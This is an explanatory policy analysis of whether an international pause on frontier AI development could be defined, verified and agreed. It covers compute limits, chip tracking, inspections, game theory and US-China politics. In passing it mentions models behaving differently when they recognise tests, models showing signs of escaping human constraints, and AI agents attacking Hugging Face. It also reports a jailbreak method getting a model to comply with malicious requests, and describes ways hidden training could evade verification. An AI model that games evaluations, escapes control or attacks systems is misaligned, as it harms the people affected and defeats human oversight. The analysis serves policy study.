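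## Whether a pause could be defined and verified

A ban on very large training runs would be fairly easy to write down and check. A halt to AI progress would be much harder, because progress also comes from better algorithms, small experiments and new uses of existing models. In June, Anthropic did not say which of the two it meant. Negotiators would have to choose one before they could tell inspectors what to look for.

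### What would stop

The simplest rule is a limit on the number of operations in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements, four of which name such a limit. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and another proposal would ban those above 10²⁵. Separate plans by the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre set the limit at 10²⁷. The first two proposals would ban a run of 10²⁶ operations, while the other two would allow it with a licence.

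The limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a fixed limit would slow development but not pause it, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

An agreement could instead list the activities that must stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, list four:

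- training the dangerous model and similar ones, including fine-tuning
- releasing those models
- giving customers access to similar models already on the market
- publishing related research

They are less sure whether developers should also stop the research. They would forbid participants to release frontier models for download, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Their list does not separately cover a company's own use of a model for AI research, the use that most worries Favaro and Clark. A pause designed to prevent recursive self-improvement would need to add that use to the list.

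### What would set it off

Alaga and Schuett would make a pause depend on test results. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls theirs the most developed pause proposal. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops the four activities above.
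3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who stop the same activities for similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

Pausing only when labs detect dangerous capabilities would interrupt much less work than a general moratorium and would give developers a specific problem to solve before resuming. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

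Alaga and Schuett do not define a failed test or a "similar" model. They favour a high threshold for pausing because stopping work is so disruptive, but a threshold that is too high would miss the models the scheme is meant to catch. Testing has also become less reliable since they wrote. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that current tests are not very reliable when models recognise them, and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A passed test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a failed test is of danger, so the scheme would tend to start a pause too late rather than too early.

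A trigger could instead depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, as the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy does. But even in November it was unclear whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. If a pause agreement had used the same wording, its members would probably have spent the autumn arguing about whether the pause had taken effect.

### Who would decide

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority.

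| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| One auditor for all | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor |
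| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest option to introduce and the least useful. A contract would be stronger, but a developer could ignore it and pay the penalty, which would have to be enormous to deter a company that expected to take the lead. They think a shared auditor is close to the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept. The auditor would apply one standard to everyone, and its access to the models would help it notice violations. But its judgement could cost developers billions of dollars, and they might not trust one organisation with that much power. Separate auditors would reduce this problem, but a developer that had fallen behind might then welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

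*Response to Coordinated pausing*, a reply by an AI governance blogger, adds that developers who fear falling behind would need a clearer account of the benefits before agreeing to pause. Competition law may also rule out some versions of a coordinated pause.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two countries had agreed to continue talks on AI safety and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposed system resembles the notification in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but without any duty to stop work afterwards. An international pause would also need someone to decide whether an incident was serious enough to act on, and a national regulator could not settle a dispute between an American and a Chinese developer. Under MIRI's draft, the United States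 and China could each veto any ruling against them.

### What would lift it

Finke examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements for guidance on how a pause might end. None of them states conditions that would end the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

A fixed end date would be the easiest condition for ending a pause to verify, but it would not depend on whether AI had become safe to develop. Companies could also spend the pause preparing to restart at full speed. A council of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might disagree with its verdict, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would try to influence it. Conditions that track safety more closely usually leave more room for dispute about whether developers have met them.

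Finke recommends a compromise in which the pause would last for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for resuming development safely. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

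That is a reasonable way to start a pause before anyone agrees on how to end it. But if the organisation still had no answer when the period ran out, the members would have to negotiate an extension under pressure. Four months' notice is also less than most comparable agreements require, so the other members would have little time to persuade a departing country to stay.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

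Suppose a developer wants to carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), so one with about 32,000 would draw about 32 MW, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the larger data centre's chips alone would cost about $1 billion.

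Smaller runs are much less conspicuous. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the size of the run.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | A large building with industrial cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | A building with cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴, above which MIRI would ban training | 320 | 0.3 MW | An ordinary commercial building |
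| 10²², above which MIRI would require permission | 3 | 3 kilowatts | Nothing |

A developer could also make the largest training run less visible by spreading it over a year, which would reduce its needs to about 8,000 chips and 8 MW. Better algorithms would also make runs less visible by reducing the computation needed for a given ability, which MIRI estimates falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 32,000 chips to train would take about 11,000 after one year and 3,600 after two.

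### From rules to checkable claims

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains how governments could turn their goals into concrete claims that another country can test. For example, an inspector could check a claim that no training run at a particular site exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

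One paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which depend on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An outside inspector is an example of oversight, and a mathematical record of a computation is a form of proof. The methods vary in maturity. According to the paper, they need further research, testing and work with governments and industry before the two countries can have arrangements they both accept.

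### Satellites and electricity records

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles what hotels and supermarkets use. At 0.1 MW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

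Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test images and missed every one below that size. They caution that the 10 MW figure comes from this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Governments can already look for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. But an image of a building does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

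Electricity records can help to identify possible data centres, because their demand stays nearly constant while most buildings use less power at night. Researchers estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW, which is few enough to investigate one by one. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and the smaller ones would be harder to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Cryptocurrency mines could also be mistaken for large data centres, since their demand is steady and some American ones can draw up to 500 MW. A government that wanted to hide a project could keep its utilities' records secret, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them at all.

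The 32 MW site in the example would therefore be easy to find if its owner did not try to hide it. If owners did try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example. They expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to hide.

### Counting and tracking chips

Chips are easiest to track when they are new, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that turns them into AI chips. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record most new AI chips and follow them to registered data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply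 chain, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The example run needs only 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the total. Even a worldwide count accurate to within 1% could miss enough chips for six such runs.

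A chip can also help to prove its own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the response arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A response within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal that a chip had gone to the wrong country, but not what it was computing, and a disconnected chip would stop responding. Regulators do not yet use the method to enforce export controls, but they could introduce it with existing technology, which would be a useful trial for a wider agreement.

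MIRI's draft also allows no more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in any one place outside monitored buildings. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which a run requires permission. The ban would therefore be much easier to enforce than the permit system for smaller runs.

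### Inspectors at data centres

An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring its large data centres. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from UN advisers, warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Inspectors could count the chips, examine records and question employees.

There are good precedents for the kind of inspections that could verify a pause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. However, no country has ever used that power, according to Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research. A right to inspect may deter violations even if nobody uses it, but the fact that nobody has suggests that governments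 are reluctant to accuse each other of violations.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors using a broad set of simple techniques could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible at sites the inspectors can enter, but less convincing worldwide, because inspectors must first learn that a site exists.

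Inspectors would be ready sooner than new technology, because governments would only need to recruit and train them. Secrecy is the larger obstacle, since AI companies would not want a foreign official to see their methods, and a government might fear that inspectors were also spies. Another article in Lawfare describes a partial solution from cryptography, in which a country runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other side that the result is genuine. For example, the country could prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed within the limit.

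### Devices that show what chips are doing

Permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. A company might keep serving an old model to customers while using part of the same data centre to train a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, describes three technical ways to distinguish the two kinds of work.

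Security features inside the chips could record which programs ran on them. This would give the most detailed evidence, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a secret way to falsify the record. Many older chips might need replacing.

Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with what the owner declared. Owners could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned hardware.

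Sensors at a computing site could measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computation the site had performed and compare the total with the declared work. Sensors are easy to add to existing buildings, but researchers have not yet worked out how to convert the readings into a reliable estimate. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared training run on a separate, trusted group of chips to see whether they got the same result.

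Small errors in that estimate matter. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of its computation. The remaining 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 16 times the level at which MIRI would ban a training run.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online analysis, concludes that checks on a data centre would substantially slow hidden training only if inspectors accounted for more than 95% of the computation, wiped the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeated enough of the work to block almost all hidden communication. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

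A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions needs much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds this promising because it could probably use existing technology and seems harder to fool than other simple measurements. But a developer might split the training between several small data centres, and methods for this are improving. Any agreement might therefore have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips.

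Estimates of when these devices could be ready depend on how hard governments try. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments and companies make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a determined country could probably get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. These views are compatible, and neither suggests that inspectors could install a trustworthy system in the first weeks of a crisis.

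The United States and China would also have to trust the same devices. If one country's engineers designed them alone, the other country's officials would have good reason to suspect a hidden function. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Both governments could start this work without first agreeing to a pause.

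### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Whistleblowers can reveal things that technical monitoring misses, such as the purpose of a project or the location of a secret building. Whistleblower programmes are also among the methods governments could introduce soonest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for reporting secret AI projects, and asylum for informants and their families.

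Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 1%, for illustration, the chance of exposure would be 87% for a project with 200 staff and 18% for one with 20. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

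If AI takes over most research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will become less useful just when a pause matters most. AI systems are also much easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But fewer people would object on privacy grounds if inspectors monitored everything an AI system did.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other country's consent by intercepting messages, tracking payments for chips and recruiting informants. Arms-control treaties since the 1970s have accepted some of this, by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar technical means of checking. Scher thinks intelligence gathering and whistleblowers are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its sources, in which case other countries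 would have to take the accusation on trust.

### Small experiments, new ideas and existing models

All these methods work best against large training runs. Research into better algorithms needs far less equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers had created about half of the new techniques behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. Eight such chips use about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four electric kettles. They could run an experiment of 10²¹ operations, the typical scale in that study, in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computers of this size worldwide.

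Secret researchers would still face limits. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and reject runs that used unfamiliar methods, so a developer who discovered a better algorithm in secret would struggle to use it on a large number of chips. Criminal penalties would discourage most people from trying. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

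Existing models are even harder to control. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Until recently, a secret laboratory needed both skilled researchers and computing power. Once a model can do most AI research, a stolen copy and a few hidden chips could replace many of the researchers. Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced government from stealing a model.

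Each time better algorithms forced governments to lower a limit on computation, inspectors would have to look for smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail. A limit on very large training runs could probably still gain time.

### The comparison with the missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Favaro and Clark cite as their precedent, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles and launchers at declared bases, watched them being destroyed and made further visits at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

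Negotiations on the treaty itself took about six years, from November 1981 to December 1987, including more than a year when the two sides were not talking. Favaro and Clark's figure of decades is fair if it includes the spy satellites and earlier arms agreements the negotiators relied on, but it overstates how long two motivated governments need to agree on inspections.

The missile inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. The treaty banned these missiles completely, so finding even one after the deadline proved a violation. Under a pause, millions of AI chips would remain legal, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what it was being used for.

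The Soviet Union did pose one similar problem, because it could keep a long-range missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts developed equipment that told the missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. AI has no equivalent test that experts everywhere would accept as proof that a model is dangerous. The lack of such a test is a strong objection to a pause that depends on measuring a model's abilities, but a weaker objection to a limit on computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

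Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty had a joint commission for disputes, but it could not impose a ruling on either country, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The public dispute had lasted five years by then, long enough for an AI developer to have completed twenty 90-day training runs.

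## Whether rival companies and states would join

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it could backfire by letting less careful developers catch up. Anthropic adds that a lone pause would not start the wider public deliberation the company thinks is missing. Many people who build AI share the first worry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking Washington to back an international way to slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by holding back but each has a reason not to.

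### Why both sides continue

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each rates the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table lists A's rating first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed. A bare promise to pause doesn't change the outcome, because each would gain by breaking it.

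An agreement with checks can change the result. Suppose each side has a chance *p* of catching the other if it cheats, and can then impose a penalty of *L*. Continuing in secret while the other side pauses is now worth 4 − *pL* on average, and pausing is still worth 3. Pausing is the better choice when *pL* is greater than 1.

If the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty must exceed about 1.1 to deter cheating. At 50% it must exceed 2, and at 10% it must exceed 10, which is more than three times the difference between the best outcome and the worst. The obvious penalty is for the other side to resume work, which would reduce what the cheat gets from 4 to 2. With that penalty of 2, pausing is the better choice only if detection is more likely than not. If the cheat had already gained a lasting lead, so that it still got 3 after the other side resumed, even certain detection would not be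 enough. Ending the agreement is therefore a sufficient penalty only if inspectors notice cheating early, which would be far easier with a large training run than with a small experiment.

### When the race is the greater fear

These values assume that each side most fears falling behind. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race could be catastrophic for everyone would rank the outcomes differently, and small changes in the ranking produce very different games.

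| What each side believes | Both pause | Continue alone | Both continue | Pause alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is best and falling behind is worst | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both continue, unless *pL* exceeds 1 |
| Winning is best and the race is worst | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | One continues and the other gives way, or they collide |
| A shared pause is best and falling behind is worst | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both pause if each trusts the other enough |
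| A shared pause is best and the race is worst | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both pause, even without an agreement |

If each side fears the race itself more than falling behind, but would still like to win, they are playing what game theorists call chicken. A side that is sure its rival will continue does better to stop, so a unilateral pause can be sensible. But each side would rather the other stopped, and so has a reason to seem unwilling to stop itself. If neither can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each continues half the time, so both continue a quarter of the time, which is the outcome they fear most. Fear alone doesn't secure a mutual pause either, because continuing alone is still worth 4 and pausing together is worth 3. The agreement still needs *pL* to exceed 1.

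The prospects are much better if each side thinks that even winning the race would be dangerous, for instance because a system that escaped human control would harm the country that built it. Suppose that, for each side, a shared pause is worth 4, continuing alone 3, both continuing 2 and pausing alone 1. If the chance that the other side pauses is *r*, pausing is worth 1 + 3*r* on average and continuing is worth 2 + *r*. Pausing is better when *r* is above one half, so each side would have reason to pause without the threat of a penalty if it had good enough evidence that the other would too.

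Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do so makes most sense if each side would rather pause together than continue alone. A company that sincerely expects to keep such an offer must either have that preference or expect to be caught if it continued. If its rivals and their governments share the preference, an agreement would mostly need verification, but if they would rather win, it would also need penalties. The debate over how dangerous AI is therefore affects how hard an agreement would be to enforce, as well as whether anyone should want one.

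### More players, a lead and the example of one lab

A two-player game has too few players to represent the AI industry. If each of six developers independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, all six would keep it only 53% of the time. With twenty developers, all would keep it 12% of the time. Governments could reduce this problem because each can bind every company on its territory. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments could cover about 90% of that computing power, so a two-player game describes states better than companies.

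The game also assumes that the players are equally advanced. A developer that is a year ahead could stop for six months and still be in front, so it would lose much less by pausing alone than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that America's lead over China would allow a pause of about six months. An individual American company could not pause for as long, because its closest competitors are other American companies.

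Real developers also make repeated choices that others can see. A lab that stopped would give others some evidence that it believed its own warnings, and might make it easier for a government to ask them to stop too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's advisory council on science and technology, made a hostile version of this argument in September. He told the labs that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also pointed out that a lab whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims, which gives it a selfish reason to slow down whatever its rivals do.

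Sacks is right that a lab can stop by itself. OpenAI briefly paused its own training in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that Altman said had forced the pause, Axios reported. But a short halt after an accident sets a lab back far less than an open-ended one, and rivals have less reason to exploit it. The episode is good evidence that labs have more freedom than they sometimes claim, but it does little to show that any of them could stay stopped for a year.

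### The American government's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei called for one in September. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that on 14 September Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took during a conference.

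Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Garekar also reports Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. But if strict rules would ruin the leading labs, the labs are not seeking those rules to protect their profits. The two arguments therefore cannot both be right about the same rules, though Trump and Sacks may have had different ones in mind.

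The argument from competition is much stronger. If AI gives its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, a president has to worry about even a small chance that China would continue in secret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way places a very low value on pausing alone, as in the first row of the table above.

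However, Trump's objection is mainly to stopping while China continues. It is much weaker against a verified pause that began in both countries on the same day, since that would preserve America's lead. He did not discuss such a pause in his September remarks, so it is unclear what he would do if China offered one, though a president who believes that the winner takes everything would have little reason to seek it.

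Superville and Tang reported that neither party's leader in the US House set out what Congress should do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted immediate action to slow development.

A president who ordered a pause might also set off a stock market crash, because about 40% of the American market is tied to expectations about AI, by Axios' estimate. Yet the government can act against a developer within days, as it showed in June when it banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. It had to use export law, because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. The June executive order on new models expressly rules out any licensing requirement, as Tanner and colleagues explain. The government therefore has some of the power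 it would need to enforce a pause, but so far it has not been willing to impose one.

### What Chinese sources suggest about Beijing

Researchers at Fudan University who analysed Anthropic's proposal in June expected it to fail for a similar reason. They wrote that major powers treat rapid progress in AI as essential to national security, and that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also thought that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated, so an agreement might cover the wrong abilities by the time it took effect. In their view, states could use a pause arranged only by companies as a rhetorical weapon against their rivals.

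Anthropic's work for the US military and intelligence agencies gives China a particular reason to distrust its proposal for a pause. Claude was the first frontier model the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks, and the Financial Times reported in June that six Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, presumed that the targets included China. The Fudan researchers add that Anthropic's two limits on military use mainly protect Americans.

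University researchers wrote the Fudan analysis, which does not state government policy. A November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is closer to official thinking. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If China's leaders believe the warning, they may fear the race enough to value a shared pause. But such warnings are easy to make, and they are useful to whichever side is behind. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken America's advantage.

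China's draft export controls, published on 16 October, are also mixed evidence of whether it would join a pause. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls would give Beijing a legal way to keep a dangerous model from spreading, which a pause would require. But they also suggest that Beijing increasingly regards its best models as strategic assets, and they would not limit what Chinese companies may develop.

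The United States and China are gathering separate groups of partners, neither of which was set up to slow frontier AI development. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai.

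### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

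Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. It noted that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

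Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported both in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

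These agreements are good evidence that the two governments can cooperate on narrow dangers while they compete. They are much weaker evidence that the two would agree to a pause, because neither country has to give up any progress to keep them. A hotline, for example, is worth having even if each side plans to race as fast as it can.

### Anthropic's own case for keeping China behind

On 14 May, three weeks before the June essay, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on the contest with China that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it fails to act and the two countries are roughly level. Anthropic wants the first future because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most powerful AI for repression and military advantage.

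The June essay names no countries, but according to the May paper, China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic's own account therefore implies that no meaningful pause is possible without Chinese participation. The company had just urged Washington to make sure China stayed behind.

Anthropic answers that a lead makes safety easier. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It argues that talks with China would go best while the United States had a large advantage. It also has some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers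 used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If such developers took the lead during a unilateral American pause, the pause could well leave everyone less safe.

A lead would also let the United States pause without anyone else's agreement. With an 18-month advantage, it could stop for a year and remain ahead. This is probably the best way to reconcile Anthropic's two positions, but the company does not propose it. Anthropic describes the lead as "breathing room" in which democracies would set rules, and in its preferred future the American advantage is still growing in 2028.

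The combination looks much worse from Beijing. A pause that began on the same day everywhere would keep China in second place, and the May paper gives China's leaders good reason to think that this is the purpose. They might accept a ceiling that let their companies catch up before everyone stopped, but that would remove the lead that Anthropic calls a prerequisite for favourable terms. Their likely suspicion has some historical support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control. Both sides had weapons to give up when they agreed to the missile treaty that Favaro and Clark cite.

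The two documents are logically compatible, since a country can try to win while preparing for a truce. But they conflict politically, because each new restriction on China makes a lead more likely and Chinese consent less likely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The June essay left out this condition, which lets Beijing veto Anthropic's offer.

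The May paper also weakens the claim that a unilateral pause would backfire, though Anthropic did not intend it to. Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to smuggled or rented American chips and to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, Chinese labs would have no better models to copy once they caught up with American labs that had paused. They would still have talented researchers and some advanced chips, so they could eventually move ahead, but probably more slowly than they had caught up. An American pause might therefore be safer for a while than Anthropic suggests.

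### A pact between rivals who do not trust each other

Goldstein lists four obstacles that Anthropic acknowledges: the shortage of time, the difficulty of monitoring, the number of developers to cover and the supply of chips. He calls China a fifth, perhaps the greatest, and criticises Anthropic for leaving it out. He still thinks the company was right to issue its warning.

Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the lack of trust need not prevent an agreement. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body. In her view, the two countries don't have to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, only that neither would benefit from an AI system that escaped control or enabled a catastrophic biological or cyber attack.

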